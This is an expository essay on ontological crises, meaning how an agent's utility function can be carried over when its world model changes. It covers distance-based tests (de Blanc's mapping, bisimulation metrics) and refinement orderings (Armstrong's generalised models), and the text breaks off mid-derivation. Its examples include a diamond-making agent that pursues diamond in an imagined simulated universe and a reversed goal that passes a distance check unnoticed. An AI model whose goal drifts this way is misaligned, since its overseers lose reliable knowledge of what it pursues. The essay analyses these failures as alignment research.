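# Orderings and Distances as Tests of Whether Values Survive a Better World Model

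## The task: judging whether values survived a change of world model

A world model is a set of possible states, with a probability for each state and, where actions matter, rules for how actions change the state. A utility function assigns each state a number for how good it is. An agent with both can plan by predicting which states each action may lead to, weighting their utilities by their probabilities, and picking the action with the highest total. But the utility function is defined only on the states of one model. If the agent replaces that model with a more accurate one that has different states, the utility function may not assign a value to any of them.

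An agent in this position faces an ontological crisis ("ontology" is de Blanc's word for a world model). *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) gives the example of an agent that models the world with classical physics and has the goal of keeping some region of space at a certain temperature. Temperature depends on the movement of atoms, so the agent's utility does too. If the agent's model changes to quantum physics, atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and the new model may not refer to them at all. The agent's utility function is then undefined on the new states, even though nobody has changed the goal or shown it to be mistaken.

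One way to avoid this problem is to define the goal in terms of the agent's sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever model the agent holds. For example, AIXI, Marcus Hutter's idealised universal agent, maximises the numbers that arrive on a reward channel. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the people who build an agent care about its effects on the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy for those effects.

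An agent may also keep acting when its goal no longer fits its world model. The article *ontology identification*, on the discussion site LessWrong, describes an agent built to make as much diamond as possible, where diamond means carbon atoms that each bond to four other carbon atoms. Its programmers know atomic physics but not nuclear physics, and they allow it only hypotheses about universes of indivisible atoms. Experiments then reveal the nucleus. The simplest hypothesis left to the agent is that an enormous computer, made of indivisible atoms, is simulating nuclear physics and feeding the results to the agent's webcam. So the agent tries to increase the amount of diamond in the imaginary universe around that computer. Its utility function is still written exactly as before, so a judge who compared only the wording would find nothing wrong.

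*Ontology identification* notes that an agent's world model can change before the agent discovers any new physics, when it merely finds a more efficient way to represent the same things. Economists have a version of the problem too. Karni and Vierø quote Lancaster's 1966 complaint about the theory of consumer choice. When a new good comes on the market, the theory replaces the shopper's old utility function with a completely new one, and even a complete map of the old preferences gives no information about the new ones. Lancaster called such a theory "remarkably empty". Values can be said to survive a change of model only if the old utilities rule out at least some of the new ones.

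The agent itself might judge such a change before adopting the new model, or the people responsible for the agent might judge it. Either way, the judge has an old model M with its utility function U and a new model N with a proposed utility function U′, and must decide whether U′ preserves U.

### Distances, orders and maps

A metric assigns a distance to every pair of things in a set. *Seven Sketches in Compositionality* (2018), a textbook of applied category theory, lists four conditions: the distance from anything to itself is zero; the distance between two different things is never zero; the distance from x to y equals the distance from y to x; and going from x to z through y is never shorter than going directly, so d(x, y) + d(y, z) ≥ d(x, z), which is called the triangle inequality. For example, the gap between two numbers is a metric, and it gives 3 and 7 a distance of 4.

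Symmetry is the condition on distances that fits world models poorly, because drawing a distinction takes new information and forgetting one does not. A directed distance seems to suit changes of model better. It keeps the triangle inequality but may differ in the two directions, like the effort of walking between two houses on a hill.

A partition divides a set into nonempty parts so that each member falls into exactly one part. Sorting a deck of 52 cards by colour gives a partition with two parts, and sorting it by suit gives one with four.

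A coarse-graining map is a function q from the states of a finer model onto those of a coarser one. It sends each fine state to the coarse state that contains it. For example, if the fine states are the card suits and the coarse states are the colours, q sends hearts and diamonds to red, and clubs and spades to black.

The block of a coarse state s, written q⁻¹(s), is the set of fine states that q sends to s. For example, the block of "red" is {hearts, diamonds}. The blocks partition the fine states, so a judge who has the map q also has the partition.

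An embedding runs the other way, from old to new. It places the states of an old model inside a larger model, which may have further states with no old counterpart. For example, an ordinary deck embeds in a deck with two jokers, where the jokers are additional cards rather than more detailed descriptions of red or black ones.

Philosophers who study belief make the same distinction. Someone who sorts people's politics into left and right, and then learns to ask whether each is libertarian or authoritarian, has split the old possibilities. Pettigrew, in *How should your beliefs change when your awareness grows?*, calls this a refinement case. Someone who knows only liberals, centrists and conservatives, and then hears of leftists, has gained a possibility outside all the old ones, which is an expansion case. The distinction may be less firm than it looks. De Canson argues in *The Nature of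 Awareness Growth* that coming to entertain new propositions consists in a growing capacity to discern. One way to treat an expansion as a refinement is to give the old model a catch-all state, "something else", for the new states to split. That may work for beliefs, but it is harder for values, because the catch-all would have needed a utility from the start and few goals specify one for "something else".

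A partial order ranks some pairs of things and may leave others unranked. The relevant order is "at least as fine as", written ≽. It is reflexive (every partition is at least as fine as itself), transitive (if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ R, then P ≽ R) and antisymmetric (if P ≽ Q and Q ≽ P, then P and Q are the same partition). Sorting cards by suit is at least as fine as sorting them by colour, but sorting by suit and sorting by rank are incomparable, because the spades include cards of every rank and the aces include cards of every suit.

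Authors disagree about which end of this order is the top. *Seven Sketches* ranks partitions by coarseness, with the finest at the bottom. From here on, the finer model is the greater one, so N ≽ M means that N is at least as fine as M and that a coarse-graining map q runs from N to M. N is then called a refinement of M. Two models that differ only in the names of their states count as the same model.

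### A room that is warm or cold

Suppose an agent looks after a room. Its old model M has two states, "warm" with utility 10 and "cold" with utility 0, each with probability 0.5, so the expected utility is 5. The agent then learns to notice damp. Its new model N splits "warm" into "warm and dry", with three quarters of the original state's probability, and "warm and damp", with the remaining quarter.

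| State of N | State of M that contains it | Probability in N | Utility of that old state |
|---|---|---|---|
| warm and dry | warm | 0.375 | 10 |
| warm and damp | warm | 0.125 | 10 |
| cold | cold | 0.5 | 0 |

The utilities in the last column are assigned to states of M. No state of N has a utility yet, and copying the numbers across would already be a decision. Whoever gave "warm" a 10 may have had a pleasant dry room in mind and never thought about mould. The diamond-maker has the same problem with carbon-14, which forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon but has two extra neutrons. *Ontology identification* points out that whether to count carbon-14 as carbon is a question of value, and that the old definition of diamond cannot answer it because the definition predates any knowledge of neutrons.

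### Continuity and monotonicity

A judge who has a distance uses continuity as the criterion, which requires nearby models to receive nearby values. Let V be the rule that gives each model its values, let d measure distance between models, and let D measure distance between values. Then V is continuous at M if for every tolerance ε > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that every model N with d(M, N) < δ satisfies D(V(M), V(N)) < ε.

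Utility functions on different sets of states cannot be subtracted state by state, so the easiest choice for V(M) is a single number, the expected utility under M. Suppose the agent keeps its two states and raises the probability of "warm" from 0.5 to 0.51. Expected utility rises from 5 to 5.1, so a small change in the model produces a small change in V(M). A rule that assigned "warm" a utility of 10 only while its probability was at or below 0.5 would fail, because the slightest increase from 0.5 would drop expected utility from 5 to 0.

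The idea comes from one of de Blanc's conditions for translating a goal. If two models have nearly the same structure, the translation between them should be nearly a perfect matching of states. De Blanc's procedure searches numerically for the translation closest to such a matching.

Monotonicity needs no distance. When one model refines another, its values must agree with the older ones on every old distinction. That is, whenever N ≽ M through a coarse-graining map q, then for every old state s the block q⁻¹(s) must have the value U(s) under the new utility function U′. In the room, the block {warm and dry, warm and damp} must be worth 10 and "cold" must be worth 0. (A block's value may mean the utility of each state in it or their probability-weighted average, and the choice has consequences.)

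The name comes from the mathematics of order, where a monotone map is a function that preserves rankings. Here the function is a rule that assigns values to a model. One model ranks above another if it refines it. With values attached, the finer model must also give each of the coarser model's blocks the same value as the coarser model does. The rule meets the criterion exactly when a finer model always gets a higher-ranking valued model.

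The two criteria apply to different changes. Moving the probability of "warm" to 0.51 adds no distinction, so if a refinement must keep the old probabilities, the new model does not refine the old one and monotonicity places no limit on its values. Splitting "warm" in two is a refinement, and monotonicity applies in full, however far apart the models are under a given metric. Continuity does not limit how much values can shift after a single large change of model. It keeps the shift within a chosen tolerance only when the models are less than δ apart, and δ can be arbitrarily small. A judge can require more, for instance that the distance between values never exceed the distance between models, which makes the map from models to values 1-Lipschitz.

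*Seven Sketches* derives monotone maps and 1-Lipschitz maps from one general definition. It also shows how to turn a directed distance into an order by keeping only the pairs at distance zero. Its example measures the distance from one region to another by the worst-case trip. The distance from Boston to the United States is zero, since anyone in Boston is already in the United States, but the distance from the United States to Boston is not. The resulting order therefore places Boston inside the United States. In a true metric, only identical things are at distance zero, so the same method relates each thing only to itself. A judge who starts from a symmetric distance therefore cannot tell from it which of two models refines the other.

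### What the judge has to ask

There may be no map from the new model to the old one. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) proposes a utility function that refers to objects in a model the agent has yet to learn, using specifications that those objects should match. If nothing in the learned model matches, the agent fails or keeps searching. *Natural Latents* (2025) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for guaranteeing that the old theory's concepts will translate. Roughly, a concept is guaranteed to translate if it explains all of the correlation between two parts of the world and can be determined from either part alone. A room's temperature meets these conditions for two thermometers on opposite walls, because it explains why their readings agree and can be learned from either reading.

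A judge should check that the map respects the model, because a bare function is too easy to find. There are six ways to send the three states of N onto the two states of M, and four of them give the wrong probabilities. For example, sending "warm and damp" to "warm" and the other two states to "cold" would give "warm" a probability of 0.125. Of the two maps that give the right probabilities, one is q, and the other sends both warm states to "cold" and the cold state to "warm". An agent that used this second map would value a cold room at 10. Its expected utility would still be 5, so a judge who looked only at expected utility would accept a reversed goal. The judge needs something besides probability to choose between these two maps, such as what a thermometer reads in each state or what happens when the agent switches on the heating.

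Requiring a new model to preserve the old probabilities can also be too strict a test. Pettigrew describes someone who assigns a probability of one third each to liberal, centrist and conservative, learns that there are two kinds of liberal, and reasonably assigns a quarter to each of the four possibilities. The total probability of liberal has risen from a third to a half. Whether the new model still counts as a refinement depends on whether the judge requires a refinement to keep that total the same.

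The judge needs a sound map to compare U′ with U block by block, and to decide whether "warm and damp" may be worth less than 10 if "warm and dry" is worth more.

There may be no map between the two models. Suppose the agent's new sensors register damp but not heat, so its new model classes the room only as "damp" or "dry". Some damp rooms are warm and some are cold. Neither model refines the other, and monotonicity does not constrain the new utilities. The judge must then find a third model that relates the two, fall back on a distance, or conclude that the old goal does not determine what a dry room is worth.

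## Testing preservation with a distance between models

De Blanc looks for a map φ from the states of the new model N to the states of the old model M. An agent with such a map can give each new state the utility of the corresponding old state. The map may be uncertain, in which case it sends each new state to a probability distribution over old states, and the new state gets the average of their utilities under that distribution. For example, if φ sends a lukewarm state to "warm" with probability 0.8 and to "cold" with probability 0.2, its utility is 8. A coarse-graining map is a φ without any uncertainty.

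φ has to meet three requirements. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, whatever names their states have. If the models are isomorphic, meaning that they differ only in those names, φ should match their states perfectly. If the models are nearly isomorphic, φ should be nearly a perfect matching. The second requirement looks idle, because an agent gains nothing by switching to a model with the same structure, but it is the limiting case of the third.

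De Blanc expects the third requirement to apply widely because both models describe the same reality, so both should resemble it and therefore each other. But models of the same reality don't always resemble each other. Classical and quantum physics, for example, make similar predictions about a gas at room temperature, but their states look nothing alike. When two models differ that much in structure, the third requirement places no limit on φ.

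### Fitting the map

The procedure works on models with finitely many states, which the agent does not observe directly. At each step the agent acts, the state changes, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, the matrix Tˣ holds the probabilities of each next state given the previous state. The matrix A holds the probabilities of each sensor reading given the current state. The subscript 0 marks the old model and 1 the new one.

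An agent could use the old model to predict what action x does in the new one. It would translate its new state into old states with φ, apply T₀ˣ, and translate the result back with a second map, φ⁻¹, which need not be a true inverse. If the maps are good, this gives nearly the same prediction as applying T₁ˣ directly. Predicting the old model's transitions through the new model should work too, and the two models should predict nearly the same sensor readings. Computer scientists call this kind of mutual simulation bisimulation.

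"Nearly the same" here means a small Kullback–Leibler divergence, D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) log(P(i)/Q(i)). This is zero when P and Q agree, and it grows as Q gives less probability to outcomes that are likely under P. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. The search then looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

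(The formula printed in the paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the matrix sizes disagree. The version above follows the paper's description in words.)

The sensor terms penalize the reversed map from the room example, which swapped warm and cold. Suppose a thermometer always reads high in a warm room and low in a cold one. The reversed map then assigns probability zero to a high reading in a warm room, so the divergence is infinite.

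The utility function plays no part in the fit. The search finds φ first, and φ can then carry any utility function across.

### The corridor

De Blanc tried this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can step left or right, and stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end, so that cell has utility 1 and the others have 0. The agent then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

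The search started from random maps, improved them in small steps, and got stuck in several local optima. The following result is from the best of ten runs.

| New cell | Old cell that φ sends it to | Chance of returning to the same new cell after φ and then φ⁻¹ | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (left end) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0.276 | 0 |
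| 4 | 3 | 0.715 | 0 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The agent still wants to stand at the right end, as most people would expect. De Blanc mentions one rival answer, that the agent should stand one step short of the end because the corridor is longer than it thought. The fit rules this out because the agent can see when it is at the end, so a map that sent new cell 4 to the old right end would predict the wrong reading.

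The round trip that starts in the old model is close to the identity, since the chances of returning to the same cell are 1, 0.851, 0.856 and 1. The paper also describes the trip that starts in the new model as close to the identity, which is generous. An agent that starts in the new middle cell returns to it only 27.6% of the time and usually ends in a neighboring cell. A good fit of this kind also does not make the five-cell corridor a refinement of the four-cell one.

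The goal in this example was easy to translate because it concerned a cell that the agent can recognise by sight. If the goal had been to stand in old cell 3, the same φ would give new cell 4 a utility of 1 and the new middle cell a utility of 0.496. The designer might have wanted this, but it is hard to say, and the fit contains no information about it.

De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and notes that it is too slow for large models. It also requires both models to have the same sensors and actions, and De Blanc leaves open how to handle continuous models or time steps of different lengths. No theorem connects the total divergence to the values, so if the search ends with a total of 0.3, a judge cannot tell whether the agent's goal has shifted slightly or badly.

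### A distance that bounds value

Reinforcement learning research has a distance with such a theorem for Markov decision processes, which are world models with actions and a reward. A Markov decision process has a set of states, a set of actions, a probability P(t | s, a) of moving from state s to state t after action a, a reward R(s, a), and a discount factor γ. The discount factor is at least 0 and below 1, and it multiplies a reward by γ for each step the agent has to wait for it. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and the value of a state under a policy is the expected discounted total of the rewards that follow. V_M(s) is the highest value that any policy can achieve from state s of model M. An agent with a utility function U on states can use it as the reward by setting R(s, a) = U(s).

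In 2004 Norm Ferns, Prakash Panangaden and Doina Precup defined the bisimulation metric, a distance between two states of one such process. Two states are close if every action brings similar rewards in both and leads to similar futures. Others later applied the formula to pairs of states from different processes without proving that it still behaved like a distance. Tao, Xu and You proved that it does in *A Generalized Bisimulation Metric of State Similarity between Markov Decision Processes* (2025).

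To compare futures, the metric uses the Wasserstein distance between probability distributions. Suppose P is a distribution over the states of M, Q is a distribution over the states of N, and d(s, s′) is the distance between state s of M and state s′ of N. A transport plan λ specifies how much probability to move from each s to each s′, so that the amounts leaving s add up to P(s) and the amounts arriving at s′ add up to Q(s′). The Wasserstein distance W(P, Q; d) is the smallest value of Σ λ(s, s′) d(s, s′) that any plan achieves. For example, let both models have the states "warm" and "cold", with a distance of 10 between warm and cold and 0 between matching states. If P gives "warm" a probability of 0.5 and Q gives it 0.6, the best plan moves 0.1 of probability from cold to warm, so the Wasserstein distance is 0.1 × 10 = 1.

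The generalized bisimulation metric between a state s of M and a state s′ of N is then

d(s, s′) = maxₐ { |R_M(s, a) − R_N(s′, a)| + γ W(P_M(· | s, a), P_N(· | s′, a); d) }.

The distance appears on both sides because the similarity of two states depends on the similarity of the states they lead to. We can compute it by starting with a distance of zero everywhere and repeatedly applying the right-hand side. After n rounds the error is at most γⁿR̄/(1 − γ), where R̄ is the largest gap between a reward in one model and a reward for the same action in the other.

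Tao and colleagues prove that

|V_M(s) − V_N(s′)| ≤ d(s, s′).

The proof is by induction on the number of steps remaining. With one step to go, the values of two states differ by at most the reward gap. With more steps to go, they differ by at most the reward gap plus γ times the difference between the average later values under P and Q. If the later values of any s and s′ differ by at most d(s, s′), then those averages differ by at most the Wasserstein distance between P and Q, with d as the distance between states.

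The metric also obeys the triangle inequality when the intermediate state belongs to a third model. To prove this, one glues a plan from the first model to the third onto a plan from the third to the second, which gives a valid, though perhaps not optimal, plan from the first to the second. A judge who has approved a change from M to N and another from N to a later model therefore has a bound on the whole change.

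The distance is more accurately called a pseudometric than a metric, because two different states can be at distance zero if they bring the same rewards and lead to equivalent futures.

### Two processes with one state each

Suppose M has a single state with reward 1 at every step, N has a single state with reward 0.9 at every step, and the discount factor is 0.9. The value in M is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …, which is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, and the value in N is 9. The only possible transport plan moves all the probability from one state to the other, so the distance satisfies d = 0.1 + 0.9d, which gives d = 1. The values also differ by 1, so the bound is exact here.

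A judge may also want to know how well the agent's old behaviour serves it in the new model. Take a policy from M and a function f that sends each new state to an old one. In the new state s′, the agent does whatever the policy would do in f(s′). The regret of this transferred policy is the gap between the value it achieves in N and the best value achievable there. Let d be the largest distance between any s′ and f(s′), and let e be the policy's largest regret within M. Tao and colleagues show that the regret r in N satisfies

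r ≤ 2d/(1 − γ) + (1 + γ)e/(1 − γ).

The proof compares the best value in N with the policy's value in N by way of M. The best values in N and M differ by at most d. Within M, the policy falls short of the best value by at most e. The policy's own values in M and N differ by at most d + γe + γr. The γr term appears because the policy keeps losing value in N on later steps. Adding these bounds gives r ≤ 2d + (1 + γ)e + γr, so r ≤ (2d + (1 + γ)e)/(1 − γ).

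That division makes the bound very loose when the agent cares about the distant future. If each of the two one-state processes has only one action, the agent has no choices to make, so its regret is zero.

| γ | Values in M and N | Distance | 2/(1 − γ) | Bound on regret | Actual regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 and 1.8 | 0.2 | 4 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 and 9 | 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 and 90 | 10 | 200 | 2,000 | 0 |

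At a discount factor of 0.9, the guarantee limits the agent's loss to 20 in a world where the most it could get is 9.

### Experiments

Tao and colleagues tested their bounds on randomly generated processes with 20 states and 5 actions, running 100 trials at each of nine discount factors from 0.1 to 0.9. The regret of the transferred policy always stayed below the bound, as their theorem guarantees. In the same test, the regret exceeded a rival measure from 2016.

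They also compared processes with coarser versions of themselves, in which half of the states took on the rewards and transitions of a representative state. If every state is within σ of its representative, the best values in the two versions differ by at most σ/(1 − γ), half of an earlier bound. The bound on errors in the distances themselves improves more, from 58σ to 20σ at a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

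*A Theoretical Analysis of State Similarity Between Markov Decision Processes* (Tao, Xu and You, 2025), a longer paper by the same researchers, lets the two models have different actions. It matches each action in one model with the best available counterpart in the other, and the worst match sets the distance. In 100 trials at each of three discount factors (0.1, 0.5 and 0.9), the regret stayed below 2d, not just below 2d/(1 − γ). Nobody has proved that it always does. If it did, the bound for the one-state pair at 0.9 would fall from 20 to 2.

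They then tried the metric on a real wireless network that served a camera, a gaming laptop and a smartphone. They built hundreds of simulators from the network's operating data, trained an agent in each one, and ran the resulting policies on the real network. The distance between a simulator and the network predicted the loss of throughput well, and the relation was roughly linear. A simpler measure, which compared only one step of behaviour at a time, predicted the loss less well.

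This is good evidence that the distance tracks what happens when an agent moves from one model to another. But the data from the network included the reward at every step, so nobody had to work out what the old goal meant in the new setting.

### The new rewards have to come first

To compute d(s, s′), the judge needs R_N, the reward in the new model, which an agent in an ontological crisis does not have. The metric can be used to check a proposed U′, but not to produce one.

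Suppose for simplicity that the room's state never changes. The distance between the old state "warm" and the new state "warm and damp" is then the gap between their utilities divided by 1 − γ, where γ is the discount factor. "Warm" has a utility of 10. If the proposal also gives "warm and damp" a 10, the distance is 0. If it gives a 4, the distance at γ = 0.9 is 60. The judge learns from this distance only that the two utilities differ.

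A judge might also use the metric to choose U′, by picking the one that makes the distance smallest. In the room, this always means copying the 10 to both warm states, whether or not that is right, since any other choice increases the distance. A designer who had a dry room in mind might lower the utility of damp to account for mould, but this would increase the distance by as much as file corruption that made the same change.

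In a worse case, the agent can heat or cool the room, and either action takes full effect by the next step. The old utilities are 10 for warm and 0 for cold, and the proposal swaps them. Tao and colleagues' version for different actions can pair the old warm state with the new cold state, and heating with cooling. Every reward then matches, and the distance is zero. The original version requires the same action on both sides, so it detects the swap, giving a distance of 90 even for the best pairing of states. The value bound holds in both versions, because the agent can get just as much reward after the swap as before, though it now does so by keeping the room cold. A small distance therefore guarantees that the agent can achieve about as much value as before, but the judge still has to ask what that value consists of. Fixing the pairing of states beforehand, for instance with de Blanc's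 sensor terms, would reveal the swap.

The objection about rewards has a partial reply. *Differentiating Bisimulation Metrics* (2026) treats the metric as a transport distance between two Markov chains, processes in which a fixed policy determines the actions. The penalty for pairing two states can be chosen freely in this setting, so a judge could use the difference in sensor readings instead of the reward gap. The distance would then need no rewards, and the optimal transport plan would suggest which old states correspond to which new ones, much as φ does.

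However, the value bound depends on the reward gap. It would still hold if states with similar readings always had similar rewards, but a judge who relied on that would again be assuming something about U′. That assumption may be safe for a thermostat, but it is less safe for the diamond-maker, whose webcam could show two identical-looking stones of which only one is diamond.

### Gained detail and lost detail

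Tao and colleagues prove that their metric is symmetric. De Blanc's total is also symmetric, because swapping the two models, along with φ and φ⁻¹, leaves it unchanged.

This symmetry is a drawback when judging whether an agent's values survived. Suppose one agent starts with "warm" at 10, learns to notice damp, and gives "warm and damp" a 4. A second agent starts with "warm and damp" at 4, loses its damp sensor, and gives everything warm a 10. In the unchanging room, the distance between the two states is 60 in both cases. But the first agent has decided how to value damp, which its old goal left open, while the second has overridden a value that its old goal specified.

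The metric has directed versions. Zurek, Chen and Hanna (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics*, describe the distance as a game between two players. In each round, a challenger picks one of the two states and an action in it. A matcher picks an action in the other state and decides how to pair up the possible next states. The difference between the two rewards is added to a total, which the challenger tries to maximize and the matcher tries to minimize, and play continues from the next pair. The distance is the total when both play optimally. In the directed version, the challenger must always move in the first state.

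This makes the distance depend on the order of the states. Suppose both buttons in state s give a reward of 1, while in state s′ one button gives 1 and the other gives 0. The distance from s to s′ is 0, because the matcher can always press a button that gives 1. The distance from s′ to s is 10 at a discount factor of 0.9, because the challenger keeps pressing the button that gives 0 and the matcher has no such button. A directed distance limits only how far the value of the first state can exceed that of the second. Taking the larger of the two directed distances restores the symmetry and limits the difference in value in both directions.

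The direction concerns what the agent can do and has little to do with how finely it describes the world. If both warm states have utility 10 and damp makes no difference to what the agent's actions achieve, the matcher can answer every move without penalty in either direction, so learning about damp and forgetting about it are both at distance zero. Telling learning from forgetting requires a map between the models.

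### Scale, patience and small steps

Whether a distance counts as small depends on the units. *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (Pérez, 2026) follows a common convention of multiplying every reward gap by 1 − γ. The distance between the one-state pair with rewards 1 and 0.9 is then 0.1 instead of 1. A judge with a tolerance of 0.5 would accept the change with this scaling and reject it without it.

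This is easy to fix by stating the tolerance as a fraction of the highest value, since the distance is a tenth of that value under either convention. Adding a constant is harder to handle. If the new model adds 5 to every reward, the agent makes exactly the same choices, since it gets the extra 5 whatever it does, but the distance rises to 50. The judge could first rescale both sets of rewards so that the worst state gets 0 and the best gets 1. This fails if the new model contains a state much better than any old one, because the rescaling then shrinks all the old differences.

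Patient agents are a harder problem, because the discount factor γ is part of what the agent wants and the judge cannot simply lower it. Tao and colleagues acknowledge that most of their bounds become infinite as γ approaches 1. The amount of data needed also rises steeply. With 20 states, rewards between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, their formula requires about six million samples of each action in each state to estimate distances to within 1 with 95% probability.

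Zurek and colleagues define their distances without discounting, as the value of the game. The distance is finite if the matcher can force the two states to coincide within a limited time, because it can then copy every move and add nothing more to the total. On a ring where a player can only step counterclockwise or stay put, however, the challenger can evade the matcher forever by switching which of the two states it moves, so the ordinary distance between any two different states is infinite. The directed distance stays finite because the challenger cannot switch. But these results concern two states of one process. States of two separate models never coincide, and in the one-state pair every step adds 0.1, so the total grows without limit.

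Small changes can also add up. Suppose an agent updates its model ten times, and each update lowers the reward of its only state by 0.1, from 1 down to 0. At a discount factor of 0.9, each new model is at distance 1 from the one before. A judge with a tolerance of 1 accepts all ten updates, and the state's value falls from 10 to 0. The triangle inequality limits the total change to 10, but that is the state's entire original value. Some kinds of error do not accumulate like this, but the triangle inequality alone cannot identify them. The judge can do better by keeping the first model and measuring every later one against it. The second update would then produce a model at distance 2, and the judge would reject it.

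## Checking that the new model refines the old one

A judge who uses an ordering doesn't need a tolerance. Either N refines M or it does not, and the judge finds out by proposing a coarse-graining map and checking it:

1. Propose a function q that sends each state of N to a state of M.
2. Check that q covers every old state. For every state s of M, q⁻¹(s) ≠ ∅.
3. Check that probabilities add up within blocks. For every state s of M, Σ P_N(x) = P_M(s), where the sum runs over the states x in q⁻¹(s).
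4. Check that actions move whole blocks consistently. For every state x of N, every action a and every state t of M, Σ P_N(y | x, a) = P_M(t | q(x), a), where the sum runs over the states y in q⁻¹(t).

In the room example, q sends both warm states to "warm" and the cold state to "cold", so neither block is empty. The warm block has probability 0.375 + 0.125 = 0.5 and the cold block has probability 0.5, so both match the probabilities in M.

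Step 2 catches empty blocks that step 3 would miss. An empty block has a total probability of 0, so step 3 catches it unless the old state also had probability 0. This exception matters because goals often cover states that the agent considers impossible. Suppose M has a state "on fire" with probability 0 and utility −1,000. A new model with no such state would pass step 3, and the agent's strongest preference would disappear from its goal.

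The right-hand side of step 4 depends on x only through its block, so all the states in a block must have the same total chance of moving to any given block. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, writes the condition for an exact map using one representative state from each block, and also lets the names of actions vary with the state. In walking, for example, "advance the free leg" refers to the right or left leg depending on which one is planted. A judge should be careful with this freedom, since pairing heating with cooling let a reversed goal through at distance zero. The usual definition also requires rewards to match, but the judge has to leave that out because the new utilities are in question.

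### When the new model corrects the old one

Suppose M predicts that the heater keeps a warm room warm for another step with probability 0.9. N predicts that it does so with probability 1 in a dry room and 0.6 in a damp one. Three quarters of warm rooms are dry, so N's average is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.9. M matches this average, but step 4 fails because the two warm states behave differently.

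Rosas has a softer version that weights the states in a block, and M's prediction passes with these weights. But the weights go out of date as the agent acts, because a room that has stayed warm is more likely to be dry than it was before. If damp rooms stay damp, N gives a probability of 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.36 = 0.84 that the room stays warm for two steps, while M gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

So the strict test rejects N because N includes the effect of damp on heaters, which the old model left out. Better models often correct older ones, and a judge who wants to count such corrected models as refinements needs a looser definition.

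### Armstrong's definition

Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, proposed a definition that allows corrections. In *Generalised models as a category* (2021), he describes a model as a triple (F, E, Q). F is a set of features, each with a name and a set of possible values. A feature may have several values at once or none. For example, white light has many frequencies and no height. A world specifies, for every value of every feature, whether the feature takes that value. E is the set of environments, which are the worlds the model covers, and Q is a probability distribution over them. Q may be partial, leaving some probabilities undefined.

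In the room example, M has one feature, temperature, with the values "warm" and "cold". That makes four worlds, including one where the room is both and one where it is neither, but only two are environments. N adds a dampness feature with the values "damp" and "dry". It has sixteen worlds and three environments. In one of those environments, the room is cold and dampness has no value.

Now let the new model be N = (F′, E′, Q′). Armstrong's refinement needs a surjective map q from some part of E′ onto E. Surjective means that q reaches every old environment. The map turns the new distribution into one over the old environments:

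Q_q(A | B) = Q′(q⁻¹(A) | q⁻¹(B)), for any sets A and B of old environments.

N refines M if Q_q is at least as good as Q, where "good" means some mix of accuracy and simplicity.

Unlike the four-step test, this allows new environments to lie outside the map and old probabilities to change if the change is an improvement. Pettigrew's example, in which the probability of "liberal" rises from a third to a half, would count as a refinement if a half is at least as accurate as a third. Armstrong has no separate condition for actions, but an environment can describe a whole history, because a feature can be the temperature at a particular time.

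He distinguishes several kinds of refinement:

| Kind | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Improved distribution | Only Q | Predicting refraction from the sine of an angle instead of the angle |
| Environment extension | New environments appear, and the old ones keep their distribution | Moving from a training environment to a wider test environment |
| Natural extension | The old rule for Q also covers new environments | Extending Newtonian mechanics from Earth to the solar system |
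| Non-independent feature extension | New features appear that may be related to the old ones | Adding electromagnetism to Newtonian mechanics |
| Independent feature extension | New features appear that make no difference to the old predictions | Letting planets that never collide rotate slowly |
| Feature refinement | New features appear and the predictions improve | Replacing the ideal gas law with the van der Waals equation |

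An environment extension uses an embedding i that places each old environment s in the larger model. The map q takes it back, so q(i(s)) = s, but q is undefined on the new environments. For example, adding two jokers to an ordinary deck lowers the chance of drawing the ace of spades from 1/52 to 1/54, but the chance is still 1/52 given that the card is not a joker. The larger deck is therefore a refinement under Armstrong's definition, although it fails the four-step test, which requires q to map the jokers to something in the old deck. A catch-all state in the old deck, of the kind de Canson defends, would meet that requirement but would again need a utility.

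Sometimes q has several natural extensions to the new environments, or none. Armstrong calls this splintering. Armstrong, in *“Generalised” models*, a set of slides, illustrates it with things that people sort into "bleggs", which are blue and egg-shaped, and "rubes", which are red cubes. Then a red, dark, furry egg containing vanadium turns up. The old categories worked only because shape and colour went together. (A utility function can splinter in the same way.)

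### Relations instead of functions

*Generalised models as a category* replaces the map q with a relation r, which may link one environment to several others in either direction. For a set E₀ of environments in the first model, r(E₀) is the set of all environments in the second model that r links to some member of E₀. The inverse r⁻¹ does the same in the other direction. The relation counts as a map between the models, or morphism, if for every E₀ in the first model and every E₁ in the second

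Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) and Q₁(E₁) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(E₁)).

If Q₀ or Q₁ is partial, an inequality also counts as satisfied when both of its sides are undefined.

Armstrong's idea is that probability flows along the links. All the probability in E₀ has to end up in r(E₀), which may also receive some from elsewhere. In the room example, r links "warm" to both warm states and "cold" to "cold". The new state "warm and damp" has probability 0.125, which does not exceed the 0.5 of "warm", the only old state linked to it.

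Some sets keep their probability exactly. Call E₀ stable if going to the other model and back returns the same set, so that r⁻¹(r(E₀)) = E₀. The two inequalities then give

Q₀(E₀) ≤ Q₁(r(E₀)) ≤ Q₀(r⁻¹(r(E₀))) = Q₀(E₀),

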